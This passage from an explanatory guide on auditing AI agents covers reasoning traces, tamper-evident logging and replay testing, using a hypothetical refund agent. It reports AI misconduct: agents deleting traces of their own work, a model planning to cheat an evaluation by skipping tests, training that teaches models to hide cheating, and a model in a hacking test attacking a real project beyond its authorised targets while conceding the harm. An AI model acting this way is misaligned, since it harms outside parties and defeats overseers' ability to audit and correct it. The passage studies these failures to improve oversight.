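For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did. Young suspects this is a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, and the result doesn't show that the models were hiding anything. A word search is also crude, because words like "pattern" or "source" can appear in a trace for other reasons and the search can miss paraphrases. But the gap is large enough to conclude that the reply to the customer is a poor substitute for the trace.

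A trace can also mention the influence and still mislead a reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models had to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the text contained arguments against the source, such as calling it misinformation, and the model then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the content. Claude's traces looked responsible, and a reader without the original instruction could not have seen that the model had replaced the task with a different one. The shop should therefore store every trace with the input that produced it.

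Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small models, argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. That is plausible for a long calculation, but less reassuring for a choice between two order numbers, which a model can make without writing anything down. The same paper cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after settling on an answer.

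These experiments suggest how to read a trace, although none of them involved refunds and nobody plants hints in an ordinary customer's message. If the agent wrote that the customer had two lamps and then refunded the floor lamp anyway, the shop would have good evidence that the agent hadn't overlooked the second order. If the trace doesn't mention the table lamp, the shop learns very little, because models often leave out things that affected them.

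### Asking the agent afterwards

On March 15, the investigator could paste the old conversation into the model and ask why it chose A-1024. The model would almost certainly give a fluent answer, but it retains nothing from its computation on March 6, so it would be working from the same text the investigator has. If the shop uses a model name that always points to the latest release, the answer may even come from a different model.

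Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations by checking the predictions they imply. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should remove the error. When they were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

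The researchers then tested whether a model has special knowledge of itself. They trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model was trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Larger models may differ, and some earlier work found signs of self-knowledge. But if the result holds for the shop's agent, asking it to explain its behaviour is no better than asking another model to read the same conversation and explain it.

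Explanations can also do harm when they sound precise. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in free text, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

In the blog post *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, business adviser Neely (2026) argues that an agent's explanation of what it did is worth very little in a dispute. This is an opinion, but the experiments support it. An explanation can still suggest what to test, and a later section describes how to test it by rerunning the case.

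### Why log a trace that may be wrong?

The best argument for keeping traces is that they can reveal a bad intention before the agent acts. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning clearly showed that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. If the lamp shop's agent wrote "two lamps, probably the more expensive one", an automated check could hold the refund. The check would miss many bad decisions, but the shop would avoid the mistakes it caught.

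Traces can also distinguish runs that look identical in a log of actions. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) imagine two runs of an agent investigating a database failure. The agent checks the same component in both runs, once because it is working through a list and once because an error message pointed there. Vispute and Kadam want agents to fill in three fields at every step: what they intend, what they conclude from the result, and how that changes the plan. With fixed fields, a company could search thousands of runs for the pattern that usually precedes a wrong result.

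The agent writes those fields itself, which Vispute and Kadam acknowledge as a weakness. It may invent a neat explanation or fill the fields with empty phrases. They compare the fields to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. The comparison is a little generous because a doctor, unlike a model, can be held accountable for false notes. They have not yet published results on how accurate the fields are.

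There are three main arguments against logging traces:

- A careless reader may treat an unfaithful trace as an explanation and stop looking for the real cause.
- A trace can repeat a customer's private details or speculate about the customer, so it may be more sensitive than the conversation itself.
- A provider that withholds the trace leaves the shop with a summary or nothing, and the shop can't fix this by improving its own logging.

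Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model in training for thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. A provider that uses logged traces to penalise bad reasoning may therefore make the traces look better without changing the model's behaviour.

On balance, operators should log the traces of an agent that can spend money, provided that they label the traces as the model's statements and restrict who can read them. For an agent that only books meetings, the traces may contain too much sensitive text to be worth keeping.

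The shop can also record the evidence for a choice without asking the model about it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and scaffolds on consequential tasks in simulated settings. Agents sometimes acted even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. A program at the shop could count how many of the customer's orders fit the complaint. For the refund on March 6, the count would have been two, which is a better reason to stop than any confidence the agent was likely to state.

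### The complete refund record

The full record adds the confidence and reasons to the fields from the previous sections. Each line is marked O for an observation by software outside the model, P for a statement by the provider, or M for a statement by the model.

```
WHAT IT SAW
O  message         "the lamp I ordered", cracked base, no order number
O  system prompt   refund-prompt v14 (7c1e40), has "ask which order"
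O  find_orders     A-1024  floor lamp  $84.00  bought 2026-03-02
                   A-1042  table lamp  $48.00  bought 2026-03-03
O  orders that fit 2
O  documents       returns-policy v6 (b20d95)
O  memory          none; nothing cut for length

WHICH VERSION
O  requested       support-model-latest
P  served          support-model-2026-02-17
O  settings        temperature 0.7, reasoning on
O  filters         input v3, output v5
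O  software        scaffold 318, find_orders 2.3, issue_refund 1.8

WHAT IT DID
O  14:02:10.705    requested issue_refund: A-1024, $84.00
M  reason in call  "damaged"
O  14:02:10.712    allowed under refund-limit v3 ($100)
O  14:02:11.040    payment-service: succeeded, receipt R-5518
O  14:02:11.302    A-1024: paid $84.00, refunded $84.00
M  reply           money for the damaged lamp is on its way

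ON WHOSE AUTHORITY
O  account         refund-agent, not shared
O  asked by        customer C-310
O  permission      create refunds, granted 2026-01-12, head of support
O  approval        not required

HOW SURE
M  confidence      0.95 that A-1024 is the order the customer means
O  kind            stated, before issue_refund, question conf-q v2
O  track record    170 of 200 checked refunds at 0.95 were right

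WHY
M  full trace      "Damaged lamp. A-1024 is a lamp, $84.00, under the
                   limit. Policy gives a full refund."
M  explanation     asked 2026-03-15: "It was the most recent lamp order."
```

An O means only that the software observed the event or text. For example, the shop can tell from this record that the customer wrote about a cracked base, but not whether the base was cracked. Similarly, the scaffold can confirm that the model wrote "0.95", but that isn't evidence that the number is right.

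The marks are reliable only if the model has no part in writing the O lines. In an example from Vispute and Kadam, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when it had requested Ashburn. A separate log of the agent's tool calls can reveal this mismatch.

The confidence would not have helped on March 6, because a refund at 0.95 passes a rule that sends anything below 0.90 to a person, even though the track record shows that such refunds were right only 85% of the time. The table lamp doesn't appear in the trace, so the investigator still can't tell whether the agent overlooked it. The explanation is easier to judge against the order list. It sounds reasonable, but A-1024 was not the most recent lamp order, since the customer bought the table lamp a day after the floor lamp.

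## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

The refund record is a file on the shop's own computers, and some people who can open it may have reasons to change it. If somebody deleted A-1042 from the `find_orders` line, the model would wrongly appear blameless. File permissions reduce this risk, but they don't let an outsider check whether anyone changed the file.

### Four entries in a chain

A hash chain makes many changes visible. With each entry, the software stores a hash computed from that entry and from the hash before it:

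h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a public hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Four entries from the refund could look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters (a real one has 64):

```
1  message from C-310                   h1 = H(0000, record 1) = 5c1a
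2  find_orders: A-1024, A-1042          h2 = H(5c1a, record 2) = e07b
3  issue_refund: A-1024, $84.00         h3 = H(e07b, record 3) = 19d4
4  payment-service: succeeded, R-5518   h4 = H(19d4, record 4) = 8f32
```

To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the top. If somebody removes A-1042 from entry 2, the program gets 77aa for that entry, but the log contains e07b. If that person then replaces e07b with 77aa, entry 3 fails instead, because its hash, 19d4, was computed from e07b. Deleting entry 2 also makes entry 3 fail, because entry 3 would then follow 5c1a.

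If the operator deletes entry 4, the first three entries still match their hashes, and the refund looks like a request that never got an answer. The operator can also edit entry 2 and recompute all the hashes after it in a fraction of a second. The new chain ends in, say, b6c9, and every hash in it is correct.

To reveal these last two changes, the shop needs a witness, a party outside its control that stores the log's length and latest hash. Suppose the witness stored "4 entries, 8f32" at 15:00:

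| Change | Chain alone | Chain and witness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 edited, later hashes left as they were | revealed | revealed |
| Entry 2 deleted, later hashes left as they were | revealed | revealed |
| Entry 4 cut off | not revealed | revealed: 3 entries, not 4 |
| Entry 2 edited and the chain recomputed | not revealed | revealed: b6c9, not 8f32 |

A chain without a witness therefore reveals tampering only if the person who changed the log didn't recompute the hashes, which is possible because the formula is public. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so it learns nothing about the customer. But it protects only what was in the log when it stored the hash. If the shop had sent one hash at 14:00 and the next at 15:00, anyone with access could have rewritten the 14:02 refund before 15:00 without leaving evidence.

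An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when the operator runs such a log, others must still trust the operator. For the same reason, a second server at the lamp shop would not count as a witness.

### Signatures and write-once storage

A digital signature is a number computed from a text with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If the shop's log program signs every hash, an intruder without the key can't produce a convincing new chain, but the shop can, because it has the key. The payment service's signature on receipt R-5518 is more useful to an auditor, since the shop can't forge it.

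An intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key stored on it. Schneier and Kelsey's 1990s paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes a defence. The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it hashes the current key to get the next one and destroys the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives at 15:00 can't compute the key for 14:02 and can't forge that entry. The trusted machine can compute every key from the first, so it can check the whole log.

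Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that no method protects entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because it then writes whatever the intruder wants. They also noted that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Preventing deletion requires storage that accepts each entry once and never changes it, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A modern equivalent is cloud storage that blocks deletion of a file until a set date. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, a program can fetch the latest hash so that the operator can copy it to such storage.

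Another suggestion is for machines to record each other's latest hash. The lamp shop and the courier company could exchange hashes every hour using almost no computing resources, and neither could then rewrite its log without the other's help.

### Proving one entry out of a million

A hash chain is slow to check because a program has to work through it entry by entry. To verify that one refund is in the log, a customer may need a large part of the log, including other customers' entries or at least their hashes.

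A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs:

```
                  root = H(b1, b2)
                 /                \
        b1 = H(a1, a2)        b2 = H(a3, a4)
         /         \           /         \
        a1         a2         a3         a4
     entry 1    entry 2    entry 3    entry 4
```

Here a1 is the hash of entry 1, and so on. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the shop supplies the entry, a1 and b2. The customer computes a2 from the entry, b1 from a1 and a2, and the root from b1 and b2. If the result matches the root that a witness holds, entry 2 was in the log.

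The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. With four entries, the proof needs 2 hashes. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log of 80 million events built this way. Proving that one event was in the log took 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain could require 800 megabytes. The tree also allows a short proof that today's log begins with exactly the entries in yesterday's, so an auditor doesn't have to download the log to check that it has only grown. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core.

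Crosby and Wallach's assumptions fit AI agents better than Schneier and Kelsey's do. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can be trusted until somebody breaks into it, while Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may cheat from the start. Crosby and Wallach rely on auditors to demand proofs regularly, and argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check.

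The best-known use of the idea is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, points out that the system uses the Merkle trees Crosby and Wallach described. Its designers recognised that a dishonest operator could show different people different logs. The lamp shop could give the customer a log with both lamps and the auditor a log with only one, and each log would pass every check when examined by itself.

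Certificate Transparency relies on the users of its logs to compare the roots they receive but doesn't specify how, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agents. In *NovaFabric*, several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. *Witness* (2025), free software for running such a witness, signs a new root only if the log extends the version it signed before.

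### Three systems for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these techniques. Its recorder writes an eight-part entry for each action, which includes the proposed action, the rule check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It leaves out reasoning traces, partly because a provider's contract may forbid logging them. The entries form a hash chain, and every 100 entries also form a Merkle tree. The recorder then publishes to a public blockchain one hash that covers the new tree and all earlier ones. Two companies in a dispute can use the blockchain as independent evidence without having agreed on a witness beforehand.

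The recorder adds little delay or storage, and publishing its hashes can be inexpensive. Writing an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and 512 bytes instead of 272. The lamp shop's refund took about a third of a second, so nobody would notice the delay. Every hundredth event took up to about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction, which a real system could do in the background. Based on measured usage and assumed fees, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower price, publishing one hash an hour would cost the lamp shop about $20 a year.

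Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because each entry stores the hash of the one before it, and no entry followed the last. The Merkle trees detected those changes too. Only the blockchain could reveal two conflicting versions of the same log. These results mostly confirm that the code works as the mathematics predicts. The paper doesn't test cheaper witnesses than the blockchain. It concludes that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits.

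Halo-record, an open-source Python package released by Brian Kuan, is much simpler. A developer adds it to an agent with one line of code, and it writes each tool call, model call or approval as one line in a chained file. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the package had grown to about 5,300 lines by August 2026, which is short enough for a customer's security team to read before trusting it. Anyone can check the chain without a key or an account.

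*halo-record*, the package's documentation, states that an operator can delete a bad day's records and recompute the chain, or never record that day at all. To address this, the package can send a count and the latest hash to a witness. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in recommending one, but the table above supports the recommendation. The documentation gives no figures for speed. Kuan told Help Net Security that the users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

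Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format instead of a program. Like the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, it is an Internet-Draft without formal standing, and the version of August 19, 2026 expires the following February. Each record contains the hash of the previous one:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record. Without it, two programs could write the same data with its fields in a different order and get different hashes. Signatures are optional. The records hold hashes of a call's parameters instead of the parameters themselves.

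The August version added two rules to the March version. Systems that EU law classes as high-risk must write one record before any action that moves money and another afterwards. The draft also lets an agent write its own log at the two lowest of five "trust levels", although Sharif considers this weaker evidence. At higher levels, the draft recommends but does not require that a separate component write the log.

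Each session should end with a closing record that contains the number of records and a combined hash. The shop could send both to a witness. Without a witness, an investigator who finds no closing record can't tell whether somebody cut off the end of the log or the agent crashed. The draft specifies a format and includes no measurements of its overhead. It competes with *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, which lists several more formats that chain or sign agents' records.

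### Unaltered, complete and true

All of these techniques protect entries that already exist. An auditor needs to know three things about a log, and they require different evidence:

| Property | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them | Hash chain and witness |
| Complete | Every event has an entry | A second record from another source |
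| True | The entries describe what happened | Comparison with the facts |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a log that is unaltered but may be incomplete. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log has a valid chain and signatures, and it lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

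Zhao also proves that examining the agent's log alone can't settle such a claim. The proof compares two possible months. In one, the agent sends three approved emails. In the other, it sends the same three and a fourth without approval, which it doesn't log. The log is identical in both, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both. If that result is "every email had approval", it is wrong for the second month. A witness doesn't help, because it holds only a hash of the entries it was given.

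Such a claim is easier to refute than to support. One unapproved email refutes it if the log of approvals is complete. Supporting it, according to Zhao, requires records that would have exposed any violation.

In an experiment, *Hearsay* (2026) treats the scaffold as a possible source of missing or false entries and compares its log with a ledger that a separate program keeps. Events found only in the ledger are omissions from the log, and entries found only in the log are inventions or rewrites. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the scaffold's log revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the ledger revealed all 28. The comparison has to be automatic, because giving a reader the ledger did not improve the reader's answers.

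Numbering messages can expose some omissions without a full second log. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, separate programs number the messages on each channel, such as tool calls. If the record skips from 40 to 42, an investigator knows that message 41 is missing. But numbering can't reveal the omission of an action that never passed through a numbered channel.

A complete, unaltered log can also contain false statements. The shop's chain would preserve the agent's message that the money for the damaged lamp was on its way, even though the agent had refunded the undamaged one. To find out which lamp broke, the shop needs evidence such as a photo of the cracked base.

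### The voting machine problem

Touchscreen voting machines that stored votes only in their own memory had a version of this problem. If a bug recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount would read the same wrong vote. In one case, officials expected a system to hold 10,000 votes, but it could hold only 3,000. More than 4,000 votes were lost, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

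In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a standard for avoiding this. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable error in the result. A machine meets the standard if it prints each vote on paper and the voter checks the paper, because officials can then compare the papers with the machine's total. If the papers can also legally replace a wrong total without a new election, the system is *strongly* software-independent.

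A log written only by the scaffold resembles the voting machine's memory. Suppose a bug in the conversion from dollars to cents makes the scaffold request $8,400 while its log records $84.00. The chain is still intact, the witness confirms the hash, and the entries are consistent with each other. The payment service's record shows $8,400, so comparing the two exposes the error and gives the shop the right figure for its books.

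The payment service is also software, so this falls short of what Rivest and Wack wanted. They recommended dropping a proposed rule that would have accepted two electronic records from different manufacturers' systems in place of one the voter checks directly. Still, the error would be invisible only if the same fault occurred in two programs from two companies. The customer can also check the amount on a bank statement, as a voter checks the paper, which is how the $84 mistake came to light.

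The payment service never received the list of orders, so it can't confirm the line that matters most to the investigator, the one with both lamps in it. Only the model's provider or a gateway could supply a second record of that line. That record would be worth paying for if an agent handled larger sums than the lamp shop's does.

### Keeping the agent out of its own log

Developers have seen agents remove traces of their own work, so an agent must not be able to add, change or delete entries in its own log. A separate program should write the entries, under an account the agent can't use, and should accept only additions.

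This is easy to arrange at the lamp shop, where the agent can only look up orders and issue refunds. It is harder for a programming agent that can run commands, because it can edit any file its account has permission to edit, including a log on the same machine. A recorder inside the agent's own program, like halo-record, is exposed to this risk unless it quickly sends its entries elsewhere. A witness would reveal a later change but couldn't restore the missing entries.

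The rule is ordinary security practice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's catalogue already includes controls for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and for dividing sensitive duties between people.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) builds the separation into the agents' design. The agents can only propose actions, and a separate component accepts or refuses each proposal. Only that component can write to the log, and it writes exactly one entry per decision. Sterling proves that this design records every decision, but the proof doesn't cover whether the surrounding software accurately records outside events, such as a reply from a payment service.

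The developers who maintain the agent shouldn't be able to change the log either. If their code shortened an order list or dropped an instruction, they could have more reason than the agent to remove A-1042 from the `find_orders` line.

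## Reconstructing and replaying a past decision

Suppose the refund record is complete and nobody has altered it. The investigator can use it for three purposes, each of which needs different fields:

| Aim | Question it can answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: explaining the decision from its record | What did the model receive, and what did each program do? | The full input, tool calls and results, versions, permissions and change log. Nobody has to run the model. |
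| Identical replay: getting the same output again | Did this model really produce this output? | The full input, tool results and settings, plus the model's weights, the random seed, the server software and the hardware |
| Repeated replay: running the case many times | How often would the system make this decision? | The full input, tool results and settings, and a model snapshot that the provider still serves |

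So far the investigator has reconstructed the decision, which is possible even after the model is gone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside party's system during a test. Anthropic didn't find it until August, and could do so only because it had kept the transcripts. But reconstruction can't settle whether the shop's agent overlooked the table lamp, because the reasoning trace doesn't mention the lamp.

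An identical replay is useful if someone suspects that the shop invented the output or that the provider served a different model. It does little to explain the decision, since getting the same refund call again doesn't show the reason for it. For a disputed refund, replaying the decision repeatedly is usually more useful, and easier because the outputs don't have to match word for word.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

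The most common cause is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) ÷ Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature. To simplify, suppose each order number is a single token, and the model gives A-1024 a score of 2.0 and A-1042 a score of 1.5. The software picks A-1024 67% of the time at the shop's temperature of 0.7, and 92% of the time at 0.2. It picks each token of the reasoning trace the same way, so one different word early on can lead to a question for the customer instead of a refund.

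Software derives these random draws from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. An operator can also set the temperature to 0 to make the software always take the highest-scoring token. Neither measure guarantees identical output, because the scores can vary.

A model's scores can vary when a decision is replayed because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's scores come from a very large number of such sums, so the differences can still add up.

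A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores for the shop's request may therefore depend slightly on how many other customers were using the service at 14:02. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the output then continues from a different token. The shop can't record this cause because it never sees the other requests.

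Engineers can remove this variation by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a method for this, and developers of open-source serving software have since added similar modes, which run more slowly. A shop could use one if it runs an open model on its own machines, but if it buys access to a closed model, it depends on what the provider offers.

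Tools and data change too. If the investigator reruns the case on March 15 with the live order database, `find_orders` will show A-1024 as already refunded. The model will probably not refund it again, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the system works.

Eventually the provider retires the snapshot. After that, nobody outside the provider can run it unless the provider has published the weights, and the shop can only reconstruct the decision. A replay on a newer model would show only how that model behaves. The shop should therefore run its replays soon after it learns of a mistake.

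### Replaying the refund 100 times

Ezell and colleagues treat their scheme of causes as a way to generate hypotheses, which investigators then have to test against the evidence. A replay in which the investigator changes one thing, a counterfactual replay, is such a test. For the refund, it could go like this:

1. Restore the input that the model received just before it chose A-1024. The investigator takes the stored text and checks it against the hashes in the record.
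2. Request `support-model-2026-02-17` by name, not `support-model-latest`, with the temperature at 0.7 and reasoning on.
3. Disconnect the live tools. The scaffold supplies the recorded order list, and it writes down any refund request without sending it.
4. Run the case 100 times, stopping each run when the model requests a refund or asks the customer a question.
5. Remove the table lamp from the order list, leave everything else as it was, and run the case another 100 times.

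The recorded results cover only the calls the agent made on March 6. If the agent requests the delivery date of A-1042 during a replay, there is no recorded result to return. The investigator can stop the run and count it separately, or have a program make up a plausible reply, but that gives the agent information it didn't have on March 6. Starting the replay just before the decision keeps such cases rare.

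Suppose the results are as follows. The third row is a further test in which the investigator keeps both orders but lists the table lamp first.

| Order list | Refunded A-1024 | Refunded A-1042 | Asked the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on March 6 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Table lamp removed | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Table lamp listed first | 52 | 17 | 31 |

In the first row, the agent pays for the wrong lamp in about six runs out of ten, so the March 6 payment was not a fluke, and other customers with two lamps are at risk. A single rerun is of little use because 38% of the time the investigator would have seen a different decision and might have closed the case.

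A refund on A-1024 is the wrong payment in the second row as well, although there the model had no way of knowing. The error rate rises from 62% to 94%, a difference of 32 percentage points. The usual approximate 95% interval for a difference between two rates is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With p₁ = 0.62, p₂ = 0.94 and 100 runs each, the standard error is 0.054 and the margin is 0.106. The true difference is probably between 21 and 43 points, so the second order clearly affects what the agent does. An agent that always overlooked the table lamp would have behaved the same way with and without it. But the replays measure a tendency, and no number of them can rule out that the agent overlooked the lamp in the one run on March 6.

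The effect of changing the list order is much less clear. The error rate falls by 10 points, but the margin of error is almost 14, so the order may have no effect. To narrow the margin to 5 points, the investigator would need about 750 runs of each version. The UK AI Security Institute's web page *Updates on AISI's work* lists a free tool, optstop, that adjusts the number of runs during a test. It repeats runs where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

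The investigator may also be tempted to keep changing things until something works. If they try twenty changes that have no effect, on average one will look effective at the 95% level. The shop should test a promising change again with fresh runs before it rewrites its instructions.

### The Mythos 5 investigation

The most detailed public replay of an agent's decision concerns a far more serious incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network but instead attacked a real software project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

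*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a replay test of whether Mythos 5 attacked its targets because it mistook real people for part of the exercise. The model had called them "personas", which suggested this explanation. If it was correct, the model should have stopped once it learned that they were real.

The researchers started from a summary of the model's earlier input, taken just before a key step in the attack. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into this summary, for example that the maintainer was not one of the test's authorised targets. They chose which ones to include at random, so that the results wouldn't depend on a particular sentence. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the tool results based on the original transcripts, and nothing reached the internet.

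They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, which makes 225 runs per model. The rate at which Mythos 5 continued the attack didn't fall as the clarifications accumulated:

| Summary given to Mythos 5 | Runs | Continued the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 clarifications | 25 | 25 |
| All 16, plus a section telling it not to attack | 25 | 3 |

With only 25 runs, these rates are rough. The exact 95% confidence interval is 86% or higher for the first and about 3% to 31% for the second. The two rates are so far apart that more runs would hardly change the conclusion. Facts about the maintainer made no visible difference, while an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks. Three runs ignored even the prohibition, which is alarming, though the researchers point out that such orders normally come in the system prompt or from the user, where a model might give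 them more weight.

They also stopped at the same point and asked the model directly about the target. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task with the same summary, it attacked anyway. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Across all runs of ten models, the models continued the attack 42% of the time.

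This is strong evidence against the simple explanation, at least for the point where the replays began. If a shop asks its agent "Would you refund an order without checking which one the customer meant?", it can't rely on the answer to predict what the agent will do with a refund in progress.

### How much depends on where the replay starts

The replays began when Mythos 5 was already well into its plan, so the 25 out of 25 result shows what the model does from that point and is little evidence of how often it gets there. The model took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 9 of the 43 original runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

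Anthropic found the same thing when it inserted warnings at different moments in its own replays. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a note that real people could be harmed cut the chance that Mythos 5 began the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum" and attributes it to the model's own progress notes, in which the model treated the plan as already sound.

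Telling the model the truth lowered the attack rate when the replay started early, but not when it started late. An operator who wants to find out when a warning still works has to save the model's input before every call, because the last input alone would have suggested that warnings don't help.

The choice of model matters just as much. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while three other models starting from the same point did so in 0–13%. If the provider had already retired Mythos 5, an investigator who replayed the incident with one of those models could have dismissed it as a fluke.

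### What the replays left open

Järviniemi and colleagues changed the original input in every run, including those without clarifications. The model's own summary had described real people as "personas" and parts of the environment as a simulation, and they replaced this with neutral wording. That was sensible for testing whether true information would stop the attack, but it means the experiment doesn't measure the attack rate for the summary Mythos 5 actually had in July. They also counted preparations for an attack as continuing it, and used Opus 5 to classify the runs.

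A model may behave differently if it notices that a replay isn't real. In just 9% of these runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning whether its tool results were simulated, so this probably didn't affect the main result much. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. A refund replay is easier to make convincing, since the agent receives a short list of real orders from the shop's database.

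The reason for the attacks is still uncertain. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated, and they found no clearly bad arguments that the person was real. They also repeated the question after each turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The model answered "simulated" more often as the attack went on, although Opus 5 judged that the new tool results favoured a link between the maintainer and the test in only one run. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. Replays can show which changes to the input alter behaviour, but testing a theory about training requires information that only the developer has.

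The researchers also found that summarised reasoning can mislead anyone reconstructing a decision. Between 15% and 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue, as did the record of the original incident. The researchers think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator who didn't know this could wrongly report that the agent had refused to continue.

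Replaying one incident 25 times can't show whether it was an isolated case, so the researchers also wrote 100 simulated scenarios and ran most models several times on each. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outside party in 60% of 500 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% of 300, and the other six models in 0% to 8% of theirs. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

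The lamp shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its 100 replays all used one customer's message. Before it changes the agent's instructions, it should collect other past messages that could match more than one order and replay each a few times with the old instructions and a few times with the new ones. The shop would learn more about how the agent will handle the next customer by replaying fifty different messages twice each than by replaying the message about the cracked lamp another hundred times.

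## Who reads the records, and what they find

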